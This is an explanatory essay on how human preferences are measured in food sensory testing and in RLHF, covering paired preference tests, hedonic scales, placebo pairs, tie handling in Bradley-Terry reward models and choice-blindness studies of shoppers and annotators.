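# Learning Human Preferences That Change with Exposure and Context: What Sensory Science Shows

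## How preferences are measured in food testing and in AI training

Sensory science studies how people perceive and judge products by taste, smell, sight, touch and hearing. Food companies use it to learn, for instance, whether buyers will like a cheaper recipe as much as the old one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially the language models behind chatbots, on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. In both, people choose between two things, and the same formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, can turn many such choices into scores. Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, traced his interest in the method to the statistics of sensory testing, where tasters tire quickly and flavour has no natural unit of measurement.

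Sensory scientists have found that people's choices between foods depend on the question, the setting and how often they have encountered the product. AI developers collect similar choices and treat them as facts about what people want. It isn't clear that this is justified, because a model trained on these choices could be learning people's momentary reactions rather than their stable preferences.

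### Panels and tests for food

Sensory scientists separate describing a product from measuring how much people like it, and they use different people for each task. Members of a trained panel learn to report how bitter a coffee is, or whether two batches of it differ at all. Members of a consumer panel are untrained and say how much they like the coffee.

*Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* (Bradley, 1953), by the statistician behind the formula, distinguishes panels that detect differences from consumer panels. For detecting differences, Bradley preferred three to ten good judges to a larger untried group. Testers often picked such judges with the triangle test, in which a taster tries to find the odd one out of three samples. Bradley also required that a judge be able to repeat a judgment. Consumer panels had to be large and represent the market, but he did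 not require consumers to repeat their judgments. A trained taster who contradicts yesterday's answer has failed at the job, while a consumer who does the same may have changed their mind or may never have had a settled preference.

The simplest question to ask a consumer panel is which of two products they prefer. The standards organisation ASTM describes the procedure in its *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* (2012), an edition since superseded or withdrawn. The tester gives each person two samples in identical containers marked with random three-digit numbers. Half the people try A first and half try B first, and each person then says which they prefer. The tester may require a choice, so that people with no preference pick at random, or may allow "no preference" as an answer. Participants should be people who buy the product or might buy it, and trained panelists may not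 take part. ASTM generally recommends testing only one pair and advises against asking further questions, because the first answer can influence the next. To detect a 60:40 split in an expected direction, with a 5% risk of a false positive and a 20% risk of a false negative, the tester needs 158 people.

According to the ASTM standard, the method establishes a preference in a single evaluation context, does not directly measure how strong the preference is, and does not cover repeated tests. ASTM also notes that preference, unlike hue, is not a property of the product, and that the result always depends on the population sampled.

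The other standard instrument is the hedonic scale, which David Peryam and Francis Pilgrim developed in the 1950s to find out which foods American soldiers liked. It usually has nine points, from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely". A rating carries one piece of information that a choice cannot: whether the person likes either product. Someone can prefer A to B and dislike both. (Scales and forced choices each distort answers in ways of their own.)

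Preference tests also differ in where they take place and how long they last. In a central-location test, people come to a laboratory or hall, taste small portions under controlled conditions, and answer within minutes. In an in-home-use test, they use the product at home for days, with their own meals and family. The tester loses control over temperature and portion size, but gets opinions based on longer experience with the product. ASTM allows the paired preference test in either design. Most AI comparisons are much more like central-location tests.

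### From a choice to a score

In RLHF, the judge is an annotator, someone paid to assess AI outputs for training or evaluation. The annotator reads a prompt and two outputs and says which output is better. Developers can also learn from demonstrations, ratings and written critiques, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes, but they usually use comparisons for the scoring stage.

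Rating scales vary. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, shows a five-point scale running from "A much better" to "B much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that allows no tie. Trainers then usually discard the strength of the preference and keep only the labels "chosen" and "rejected". The chosen output is the one the rater preferred, but it may still be poor or incorrect. Developers typically buy such data in weekly batches from specialist firms. Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000 and expects teams to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones.

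Annotators do a consumer panel's job when they say which output is better, but they work to instructions, as a trained panel does. According to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies the textbook, OpenAI wrote pages of guidance for the annotators of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on ranking outputs as helpful, truthful and harmless. Many annotators are professionals, whereas ASTM wants actual or likely buyers, and they judge many pairs, whereas ASTM would generally have each person judge only one. Lambert lists it as an open question whether annotators follow the instructions or their own values. If they follow the instructions faithfully, the data mostly record the company's preferences rather than the annotators' own.

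Whatever the choices mean, the next step is arithmetic. In its original form the Bradley–Terry model gives every item a positive strength and sets the chance of choosing one item over another at its share of their combined strength. (Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same thing for chess players in 1929.) If an item's score r is the logarithm of its strength, the formula becomes:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

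Equal scores give 50%, and the chance climbs towards 100% as A's lead grows.

Bradley's 1982 chapter includes a taste test of four versions of one product. Testers preferred version 2 to version 1 in 112 of 140 comparisons, or 80%. Putting 0.8 on the left of the formula gives exp(rA − rB) = 0.8/0.2 = 4, so version 2's score is higher than version 1's by ln 4, or about 1.39.

With only two products, the score would just be the percentage in another form. With four, one set of scores has to fit all the pairs at once. Bradley's fitted strengths for versions 2 and 1 are 0.5193 and 0.1082, a difference of about 1.57 in natural logs, so the model predicts that 83% of choices would go to version 2. The actual figure was 80%, and a statistical check gave no reason to doubt the model. Fitting all the pairs together also lets the model predict comparisons that never took place. For example, tasters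 never compared versions 3 and 4, but the fitted strengths imply that about 62% of choices would go to version 3.

AI developers want this ability on a far larger scale. A reward model is usually a language model with an extra layer that gives a single number, the score, to any output for any prompt. Lambert derives its training method from the formula step by step in *Lecture 2*. For each comparison, the loss, which training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. With a gap of 1.39 between the two scores, the loss is 0.22 when an annotator picks the higher-scoring output and 1.61 when an annotator picks the other one. If 80% of annotators pick A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is ln 4 (about 1.39) higher than the other output's.

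A reward model predicts which output people will prefer from the difference between the outputs' scores, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, concludes that a reward model can be interpreted only through the comparisons and rankings it implies. Its scores therefore have no neutral point like "neither like nor dislike" on a food rating scale, and it can rank two outputs correctly even when annotators dislike both.

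The developer then trains the language model to write outputs that score highly. The reward model scores each output, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The developer subtracts a penalty that grows as the language model drifts from its starting version, because a reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything annotators have judged. A food company uses a paired preference test to decide whether to launch an existing recipe, advertise it as the favourite, or replace it with something cheaper, whereas an AI developer uses the score to train a model that keeps producing new outputs no annotator has seen.

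Direct preference optimization (DPO) applies the same formula without a separate reward model. It scores an output by how much more probable that output is under the model being trained than under its starting version, measured on a logarithmic scale and multiplied by a constant. Training adjusts the model until the gaps between these scores match the annotators' choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the reward difference is still implicit in DPO and that the problem of whose preferences it represents remains.

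RLHF no longer dominates training as it did when ChatGPT appeared. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the change from the single pipeline of 2022, through recipes that reward answers a program can check, to the 2026 practice of training many specialist models and merging them into one. AI judges have also taken over much of the remaining comparison work because they are cheaper. According to Lambert's *Lecture 7*, from the same 2026 course, a human preference costs between one dollar and ten or more, and an AI judgment costs less than a cent. Yet Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive moat. Some research finds that it works best to send the hard cases to people and most of the rest to AI, and evaluations by AI judges still need checking against human ones. Training still relies on human preferences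 for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better or which tone is kinder, and these are probably the questions on which people are least likely to have settled views.

### What a score has to mean

Developers want more from a score than a summary of past clicks. They want outputs that people will still be glad of next month. Getting from the one to the other takes five premises:

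1. The annotator prefers one of the two outputs.
2. The recorded answer is that preference.
3. The annotator would give the same answer again.
4. The preference holds in other settings and under other wordings of the question.
5. The preference survives continued use.

If all five hold, a higher score means an output that people will go on preferring.

Nobody in the field explicitly endorses this whole list, but parts of it are nearly explicit. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) identify three assumptions in standard practice: that each person has a preference about the output, that the task captures it, and that pooling recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They doubt that preferences always exist and that the task always captures them. Where one output is clearly better, they expect stable preferences and valid answers. They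 worry about judgments of harm, political neutrality or emotional support, where an annotator may have had no view before being asked. Some of the resulting answers are non-attitudes, given by people with no opinion, and these violate premise 1. Others are constructed preferences, which people form while answering, based on whatever the question and setting make salient. A constructed preference may be real while the annotator is looking at the screen, but it is a problem for premises 3 and 4.

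Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper contains an early example of how pooling people's judgments can mislead. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each diet came up in ten comparisons per taster. One taster chose the pork from the first diet once, the other seven times. When their results are pooled, the diets win 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which looks like near-indifference and describes neither taster. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that pooling annotators' comparisons likewise yields a score that depends on who took part and how the developer combined their answers, not a neutral "human preference". This problem is serious, but it is separate from the five premises, each of which can fail even with a single annotator.

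The Bradley–Terry model does not need premises 1 and 2, but people need them to call its result a preference. Bradley's 1953 list of the model's assumptions states that each item has a true rating, that separate observations are independent, and that the ratings determine the probability of each choice. The basic version also does not allow ties. None of these assumptions concerns what annotators think or feel. Annotators who flip coins satisfy the model, with a gap of zero between the items' ratings. Annotators who always pick the longer output also fit it, although the scores become extreme and measure length.

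Premise 3 applies in a weaker form. The odds of choosing A over B must hold steady while the developer collects the data, but no individual has to be consistent. Suppose again that 80% of answers favour A. Perhaps 80 annotators in 100 would always choose A and the other 20 never would, or perhaps each of the 100 chooses A four times in five. An older model by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which gives results very similar to Bradley and Terry's, suggests how the second case could arise: the same product produces a slightly different sensation on each tasting, and the person reports whichever sensation was stronger. Both groups yield a gap of 1.39. If everyone is asked a second time, nobody in the first group changes their answer, but about a third of the second group do, because each person's chance of giving the same answer twice is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Only repeated questions to the same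 person can distinguish these cases, and ASTM's standard leaves out repeated tests. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a related result: when annotators differ in their preferences, choices between pairs cannot reveal the underlying mixture of preferences, and identifying it requires rankings of three or more outputs.

The model's assumptions can also fail within a single dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* points out that if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Independence between judgments is also doubtful when one annotator works through a long queue, and Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, mentions preferences that shift during the labelling itself. Still, Bradley's fairly extensive experience was that the model usually fits data from food technology and consumer testing, and that when it doesn't, one product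 often has some characteristic that the others lack. A good fit means that the choices in one batch are consistent with each other, but it is not evidence of what the same people would choose in another setting or at another time.

Premises 4 and 5, and premise 3 in its full form, apply only when a developer trains a system on the score and releases it to the public. A reward model takes only the prompt and the output as inputs. It leaves out the day, the device, the wording of the question put to the annotator, and how many times the person has already seen that style of answer. The three premises amount to the claim that these factors make no difference, so leaving them out does no harm. (Some later versions of the Bradley–Terry model let scores change over time.) Lambert thinks this claim was inherited from reinforcement learning, which developed around fixed rewards, whereas human preferences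 drift with experience. In an early post on the newsletter Interconnects, Lambert had already named two likely causes of this drift, the mere exposure effect, by which people come to like what they meet repeatedly, and hedonic adaptation, by which a change in happiness fades.

Continued use is the hardest of these to check, because even evidence that fully supports premise 3 doesn't settle it. Someone may sincerely pick the same chatty, flattering output in a one-minute comparison on ten different days, yet be sick of an assistant that writes that way after using it for a week.

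## What a paired choice or a rating records

The first two premises are that an annotator prefers one of two outputs and that the recorded answer is that preference. Sensory scientists test the same premises for food with a placebo pair, which is two identical samples presented as if they might differ. They ask someone which sample they prefer.

### Preferences between identical samples

Most people given two identical samples still say they prefer one. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave these "placebo pairs" to more than 2,000 consumers in a series of experiments. When the samples were potato chips and the answer sheet had a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose that option. Listing it first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference.

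When the sheet offered more ways to say "no preference" (two or three), up to about 60% of people chose one. The chips were the same, so more than two in five of the people who stated a preference on the short form would presumably not have stated one on the longer form.

The researchers also inferred preferences from ratings. Each person rated both chips on a hedonic scale, and equal ratings counted as no preference. This too produced more "no preference" results than asking directly. Korean consumers gave fewer of them than Americans under both methods. This difference is hard to explain by politeness towards the tester, because when the sheet offered two "no preference" options, only the Koreans who answered anonymously differed significantly from the Americans.

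Some of these preferences could be real, because even chips from the same bag differ and someone may have eaten a saltier one. But that can't explain why extra boxes on the form made so many preferences disappear. People also reported preferences between identical juices, which should vary less from sample to sample. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave identical grapefruit juices to 96 Americans and 192 Japanese, and only 24% of the Americans' answers and 9% of the Japanese answers were "no preference".

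In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) also found that a majority of people reported preferences between identical samples, in this case of chips, orange juice and chocolate chip cookies. They compared a direct choice with two rating scales, and the scales produced slightly fewer false preferences. A six-point scale that mixed liking with intention to buy produced the fewest, which the researchers attributed to its having fewer points, not to its wording. Two ratings are more likely to match by chance on a scale with fewer points, so a low rate of false preferences is weak evidence that a format is accurate.

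Kim and colleagues treat false preferences as a measure of the test's hidden demands, meaning the cues about what sort of answer is expected. Someone handed two cups and asked which is better will reasonably assume that they differ. An annotator comparing outputs gets the same cue and is paid to act on it.

### Using the placebo pair as a baseline

If people state preferences between identical samples, their answers to such a placebo pair are a better baseline than assuming that everyone would answer "no preference". Suppose a company gives 100 people two identical juices, and 35 prefer the first, 35 prefer the second and 30 have no preference. It then asks 100 other people to compare its new recipe with its old one, and 45 prefer the new recipe, 30 prefer the old one and 25 have no preference.

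A chi-squared test measures how far these answers are from the baseline. For each possible answer, the tester takes the difference between the observed and expected numbers, squares it and divides by the expected number.

| Answer | Expected, from identical juices | Observed, new against old | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers new recipe | 35 | 45 | 100/35 = 2.86 |
| No preference | 30 | 25 | 25/30 = 0.83 |
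| Prefers old recipe | 35 | 30 | 25/35 = 0.71 |

The total is 4.4, but with three possible answers it would have to exceed 5.99 for the company to conclude, at the usual 5% risk of a false positive, that people answered differently than they would with identical juices. The new recipe may still be better. The same percentages from 200 people would give 8.8, which is easily enough for that conclusion if the baseline is exact.

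The choice of baseline can decide the result. A tester who expected a third of people to give each answer would get a chi-squared of 6.5 from the same 100 people and conclude that there was a preference. *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) appears to use this baseline. It reports that 43.9% of people preferred an AI's annotations of ableist language, 23.4% preferred a human's and 32.7% had no preference, with a chi-squared of 6.80. Those figures match 107 people tested against equal thirds. The choice doesn't change the result here, because a 35-30-35 baseline would give 6.84. But people would split into equal thirds if they ticked boxes at random, and they may answer quite differently when comparing identical things.

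The baseline is itself an estimate. In *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014) examined a proposed test that compares answers with a norm for identical samples in the same product category. They found that it gives too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. The juice company's baseline has this problem because it comes from only 100 people. A test that allows for error in both groups gives a test statistic of about 2.1 instead of 4.4. If the recipes were the same and the company treated its baseline as exact, it would find a difference about 22% of the time instead of 5%. With 2,000 people in the baseline group, this would fall to just under 6%. Christensen and colleagues identified two tests that work well at ordinary sample sizes.

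A baseline from one population may also be wrong for another. If 20% of people had no preference between two grapefruit juices, that would be slightly below the American figure for identical juices and more than double the Japanese one.

*A Thurstonian Model and Statistical Inference for the 2-Alternative Choice Test* (Bi, Lee and O'Mahony, 2015) offers a way to separate what people feel from how readily they report it. In its version of Thurstone's model, a person reports a preference only if one sample's sensation is stronger than the other's by more than a threshold. The model estimates both this threshold and the average distance between the products. Identical samples make the threshold easier to estimate because their true distance is zero. When such a model is fitted to the grapefruit juice figures, the estimated threshold for the American consumers is nearly three times that for the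 Japanese consumers. The Japanese consumers may therefore have reported more preferences than the Americans without having stronger ones.

Testers can also use placebo pairs to screen people. When analyzing the real pair, they drop anyone who stated a preference between identical samples. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, note that this greatly reduces the sample. At the rate found for potato chips, a panel of 200 would shrink to about 60. The researchers lost fewer people when the response options were about buying instead of liking. Screening also discards real information, because someone who invents a preference between two identical chips may still have a strong one between salted and unsalted chips.

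### What a rating scale records

Ratings have other distortions. The steps on a nine-point hedonic scale are unequal, as *A listener preference model for spatial sound reproduction, incorporating affective response* notes in explaining its choice of scale. Averaging the answers treats them as equal, so going from "like slightly" to "like moderately" counts as much as going from "like very much" to "like extremely". People also avoid the end points. *Sensory acceptability of biofortified foods and food products*, a systematic review, notes that this can create a ceiling: if someone never goes above 8 and already gives a good product 8, they cannot score a better one higher. The range people use also varies by country. *Disconfirmation of Taste as a Measure of Trust in Brands* reports that Thai respondents use less of the nine-point scale than Americans do.

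One remedy is to space the labels according to how strong a feeling each conveys. *Methods for Evaluating Emotions Evoked by Food Experiences* describes a scale that does this, Schutz and Cardello's labelled affective magnitude scale. In the version used by *The Association between Salt Taste Perception, Mediterranean Diet and Metabolic Syndrome*, people mark a 100-millimetre line that runs from "greatest imaginable dislike" to "greatest imaginable like", with "neither like nor dislike" in the middle. This leaves room at the top for unusually good products, but ratings of ordinary ones can cluster together because few foods come close to the greatest pleasure imaginable. The study of spatial sound removed the two most extreme labels from a similar scale to avoid this.

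Testers use just-about-right scales for properties such as sweetness, usually with five points from "much too little" to "much too much". Critics object that such a scale measures intensity and acceptability together. An answer of "too sweet" depends both on how sweet the drink tasted and on how sweet the person wanted it to be, so two people who perceive the same sweetness can give opposite answers. *A Cross-Cultural Evaluation of Liking and Perception of Salted Butter* dealt with this by also asking people how intense each flavour was and how much they liked it.

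Asking annotators which answer is more helpful mixes the same two tasks, at least in part. They have to work out what each output is like, including how detailed it is and whether it is correct, and then decide how much detail or caution is desirable. Helpfulness differs from sweetness in that nobody wants only a moderate amount of it, but it depends on properties that do have an ideal level, such as length.

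Disagreements between annotators support this reading. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined pairs on which annotators disagreed in two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Differences over how long or detailed an output should be contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2, whereas errors contributed to 14% and 24%. In one pair, the outputs answered a question about whether a gold or silver necklace makes the better gift, one in 356 words and the other in 53. The annotators almost certainly agreed on which output was longer but preferred different lengths.

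A label of "more helpful" reveals little about why an annotator chose an output. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), a study of how annotators read, gives an example in which someone asked for interesting flavourings to mix into beef patties. The rejected output suggested a teriyaki marinade or a Cajun mix. The chosen one said that people have used mayonnaise and mustard, and added that mayonnaise is used as a weapon. Estimates of where the annotator looked showed attention concentrated on that odd remark. Perhaps the annotator found it funny, but the reward model receives only the label.

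Developers can ask the two questions separately, as food testers do. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026) asked 100 annotators which of two answers looked more like the work of a real user of a discussion platform, and which they would rather like or endorse. But both questions were on the same page, so ASTM's reason for advising against further questions also applies here.

### What a reward model learns from near-equal outputs

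Many AI datasets lack a "no preference" option, so annotators who can't tell which of two outputs is better have to pick one. These random picks cause problems when one output is somewhat better and only some annotators notice, but not when the outputs are equally good.

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out the effect using a version of the Bradley–Terry model that allows ties, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967:

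P(A over B) = exp(rA)/(exp(rA) + θ exp(rB))

The chance of choosing B has the same form with A and B swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula reduces to the ordinary one, while larger values give more ties. For two equally good outputs, the probability of a tie is (θ − 1)/(θ + 1). A θ of 2 gives ties a third of the time, close to the rate of "no preference" answers for identical potato chips when the answer sheet had one such option. A θ of 4 gives 60%, similar to the rate with the longer answer sheets. A developer could estimate θ from placebo pairs. For text, these would have to be two wordings of the same content, because an annotator would notice an exact copy.

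In the ordinary model, two outputs A and B whose true scores differ by 1.39 produce an 80:20 split. If θ is 2, about 67% of annotators prefer A, 11% prefer B and 22% see a tie. If the developer makes the undecided 22% choose and they split evenly, A gets 78% of the choices and the ordinary model learns a gap of 1.25. If θ is 4, 44% of annotators are undecided, A gets 72% of the choices and the learned gap is 0.95. Liu and colleagues proved that forced random choices always shrink the gap, but never by more than the logarithm of (1 + θ²)/(2θ).

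The better output still gets the higher score, and the shrunken gap correctly predicts what people will do when forced to choose. But small gaps shrink proportionally more than large ones, so the model underrates modest improvements most. If every gap shrank by the same proportion, a developer could make up for it in later training by reducing the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Liu and colleagues corrected for the shrinkage when training on an Anthropic dataset without ties. In a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy in predicting the dataset's choices from 53% to 60%. AI judges preferred the outputs of a larger corrected model in 54% to 56% of the comparisons that had a winner. The researchers also wanted to test training on ties directly, but human tie labels were scarce, so they had two AI models label the ties. Of more than 160,000 pairs, one model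 labelled 847 as ties and the other labelled 3,553, about four times as many.

Annotators who always break ties the same way distort the reward model more than those who choose at random. Suppose θ is 2 and people consider two outputs equally good. If the undecided third of annotators all pick the longer output, it wins 67% of the choices, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.69 between the two. Further training will then raise the reward model's score by making outputs longer.

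Reward models tend to prefer one side of a tie. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability that several reward models gave to the response they preferred in pairs that most annotators had called ties. It ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. Some of this is unavoidable, since the probability of the preferred response can't fall below 0.5 and any random error pushes it up. But Skywork, a publicly available model, averaged 0.76 on these ties and only 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed on a winner. Training on all the annotators' answers instead of the majority's lowered the figure for ties in MultiPref from 0.66 to 0.58. It also lowered the figure for clear preferences from 0.79 to 0.67, so it mostly made the model less confident overall.

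*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests for the same fault with questions that have several equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The leading models of 2025 scored between about 67 and 91 out of 100.

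A tie option helps only if developers collect ties in a usable form and keep them, which they often don't. *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models* (2024) followed Meta's Llama 2 and let annotators signal a tie by marking one output "negligibly better". *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) collected three to five judgments per pair and kept the three that agreed most. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used only "much better" judgments for testing, because people were too inconsistent when they repeated the "slightly better" ones. These choices make the data cleaner but remove much of the evidence that people were close to indifferent.

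Anyone who keeps ties has to decide what they mean. On public comparison sites, users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a draw. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, found that 30% to 40% of votes in three such datasets were draws. Rating systems treat a draw as a sign that the models are equally good and move their ratings closer together. But draws were hardly more common between closely rated models. They were 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones. Ignoring draws when updating ratings also made predictions slightly better, even though draws were still among the outcomes to be predicted. These results are good evidence against using draws to compare models overall. They matter less for reward models, which score individual outputs, because two correct answers to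 an easy question may well deserve equal scores.

How often an AI judge declares a tie depends heavily on the set-up. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), one small model called 92% of comparisons ties when prompted to reason step by step. Including examples of judgments in the prompt reversed the models' tendency towards ties. A developer who replaces annotators with an AI judge still has to find out how readily that judge reports a preference.

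### Do ratings and choices agree?

If an annotator has a definite preference and both formats record it, ratings and choices should agree. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared the two on outputs from an early chatbot. They collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct choices between the same outputs, with "equal" allowed. They then converted the ratings into preferences by treating the higher-rated output as the preferred one.

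The two methods disagreed on 59% of 500 comparisons. In most of these disagreements, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. They produced opposite winners in only 14.2% of all comparisons. As with the potato chips, ratings produced more ties than choices did (41% versus 31%).

That makes the headline figure less alarming, but the agreement is still poor. The two methods agreed on 41% of comparisons, and chance alone would give about 33%, given how often each method produced each answer. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed about a third of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from differences between annotators, who often disagreed with each other even when making the same kind of judgment. In one example, though, annotators making choices preferred an output for its density, while those giving ratings marked it down for the same quality.

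The format of the human evaluation also affected which trained system looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on choices, both supplied by an AI model, and used each to select the best of 64 outputs. When human judges chose between outputs directly, selection by the choice-trained model raised the win rate against a reference system by 11.2 percentage points, compared with 5.3 for the ratings-trained model. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points, which put the ratings-trained model slightly ahead.

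In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (May 2026), Zhao, Lin and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using paintings instead of AI outputs. They asked 15 specialists in Chinese painting to judge 150 works on qualities such as composition and brush technique. Each expert rated 50 paintings from 1 to 5 and then, after two days' rest, compared the same paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for choices and 0.697 for ratings. All five experts in a group agreed on 42% of pairs when choosing, but on 29% when the researchers derived the choices from ratings. The advantage of choices tended to be larger for more subjective qualities such as artistic conception.

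This is partly because the experts used the rating scale so differently. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's 3.65, and the share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. Choices avoid this problem, although the experts also differed in how often they used ties, from never to about a quarter of the time. The design also favoured choices, because the experts already knew the paintings when they started comparing them and spent about 108 hours on choices but only 7 on ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that choices kept their advantage when they equalised the number of judgments, but equalising the number can't remove the effect of familiarity.

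Agreement is also a limited test, because people can agree when they are all reacting to the same irrelevant feature. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI judges react to irrelevant features, using an experiment that resembles a placebo pair. They took outputs that followed every formatting instruction and rewrote them to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering while still following them all. The judges were told to consider only whether the outputs followed the instructions, so every pair should have been a tie. The judges called only 2% to 7% of pairs ties when they compared the outputs directly, but gave both outputs the same score 85% to 93% of the time when they scored each one separately from 1 to 7.

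This experiment favored separate scoring, because a judge can give top marks to two outputs that meet every requirement without looking closely, much as a food rating scale with a low ceiling hides differences between good products. In a second experiment, which used ordinary conversations, the researchers rewrote the output a judge had rejected to add one of the same features. The judge changed its preference in about 35% of direct comparisons but only 9% of cases with separate scores. The judges were AI models that are fairly small or old by now. If human annotators behave similarly, paired choices show greater agreement partly because they draw attention to whatever differs, including things that don't matter.

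Some researchers combine the two formats. Zhao and colleagues used choices to order the paintings and set the scale with ratings on which experts closely agreed. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) proposes finding the good candidates with cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, then separating the closest ones with comparisons. This method beat existing ones in simulations, but the simulations give every item a fixed quality that ratings and comparisons both measure with noise. If the annotators in Bansal and colleagues' example really valued density when choosing and disliked it when rating, no such quality existed, and collecting more choices and ratings would not reveal one.

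## Whether people notice when their recorded choice is changed

Researchers can test whether a recorded choice matches what someone wanted by handing them the wrong item and seeing whether they object. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had not chosen, and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed no more than 26% of the swaps and often gave reasons for a choice they had not made. The researchers called this failure to notice "choice blindness".

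### Jam and tea in a supermarket

*Magic at the marketplace* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2010) tested whether shoppers notice when their choice is switched. The study took place in a supermarket in Lund, Sweden, with 180 shoppers who thought they were helping with a quality test. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, rated them, and chose the jam and the tea they preferred. The experimenters then asked them to try each preferred sample again and explain why they liked it better. Each jar had a lid at both ends and a divider in the middle, with a different product in each half. For either the jam or the tea, an experimenter turned both jars upside down while closing them, so the shopper's second sample came from the product they had rejected.

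Shoppers objected on the spot to about 14% of the swaps. In another 6% or 7% of cases, they said at the end that they had noticed, sometimes only after hearing about the trick. In about 12% of cases, they remarked that the sample seemed stronger, sweeter or otherwise different the second time, without realising that it was the other product. If all of these count as detections, shoppers detected 33% of the jam swaps and 32% of the tea swaps.

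Shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps in total even when the flavours were very different, as with cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, or mango tea and tea smelling of the aniseed drink Pernod. They objected immediately to no more than a fifth. Yet they could apparently taste the difference. On a ten-point scale of how easy the samples were to tell apart, their average rating was 7.3 for jam and 8.0 for tea, and shoppers who had missed a swap gave similar ratings to those who had received the right product. Missing a swap also did not significantly lower their confidence in their choice.

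Some shoppers may have had little preference between the two samples. Even those who rated both the same had to pick one, and with jam, though not tea, shoppers caught more swaps when their two ratings were further apart. The researchers also promised half the shoppers a jar or packet of whatever they chose, expecting this to make them more attentive. With tea, however, shoppers promised a gift detected 20% of the swaps, while the others detected 46%. Hall and colleagues suspect that the shoppers without a gift claimed to have noticed more swaps than they really had. Shoppers may also have been less willing to complain to someone who was about to give them a gift.

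### Swapped answers in an annotation task

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to AI training. Fifty people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of short AI outputs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of preference judgments. After half of the choices, a new page showed one output under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", with a prompt for a written reason. Four times per person, the page showed the output the person had rejected. The page had no A or B label and did not show the other output.

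The annotators pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%) and missed the other 91%. All 18 detections came from 11 people, while the other 39 missed all four of their swaps. Wu's 95% confidence interval for the share missed is 86% to 94%, but it assumes the 200 trials were independent, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

AI raters then compared each justification with both outputs, and Wu checked their classifications by hand. Apart from the explicit objections, the justifications were of three kinds.

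| Wu's category | What the annotator wrote about | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The swap itself | 18 | 9% |
| Recall | The output they had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Accepted | The output on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Generic | Nothing specific to either output | 71 | 35.5% |

One annotator in the "recall" group praised the detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which was in the output they had chosen but not in the one shown on the page. A typical generic answer was "Good response. I like it". For a question about why Lucifer is called the morning star, an annotator in the "accepted" group chose the output that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other output, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. The annotator praised this as "specific and accurate information".

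Wu treats the "recall" answers as a sign of implicit memory. A more ordinary explanation is that these annotators never read the page, assumed it showed the output they had chosen, and wrote their reason from memory. In either case, they remembered something specific about that output, so they probably hadn't chosen at random.

### Why people might not object

To object to a swap, people must remember their choice, see that the page shows something else, decide that the mistake isn't theirs, and think it worth mentioning. If someone doesn't object, we can't tell from that alone which step failed. Nine of Wu's annotators never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards.

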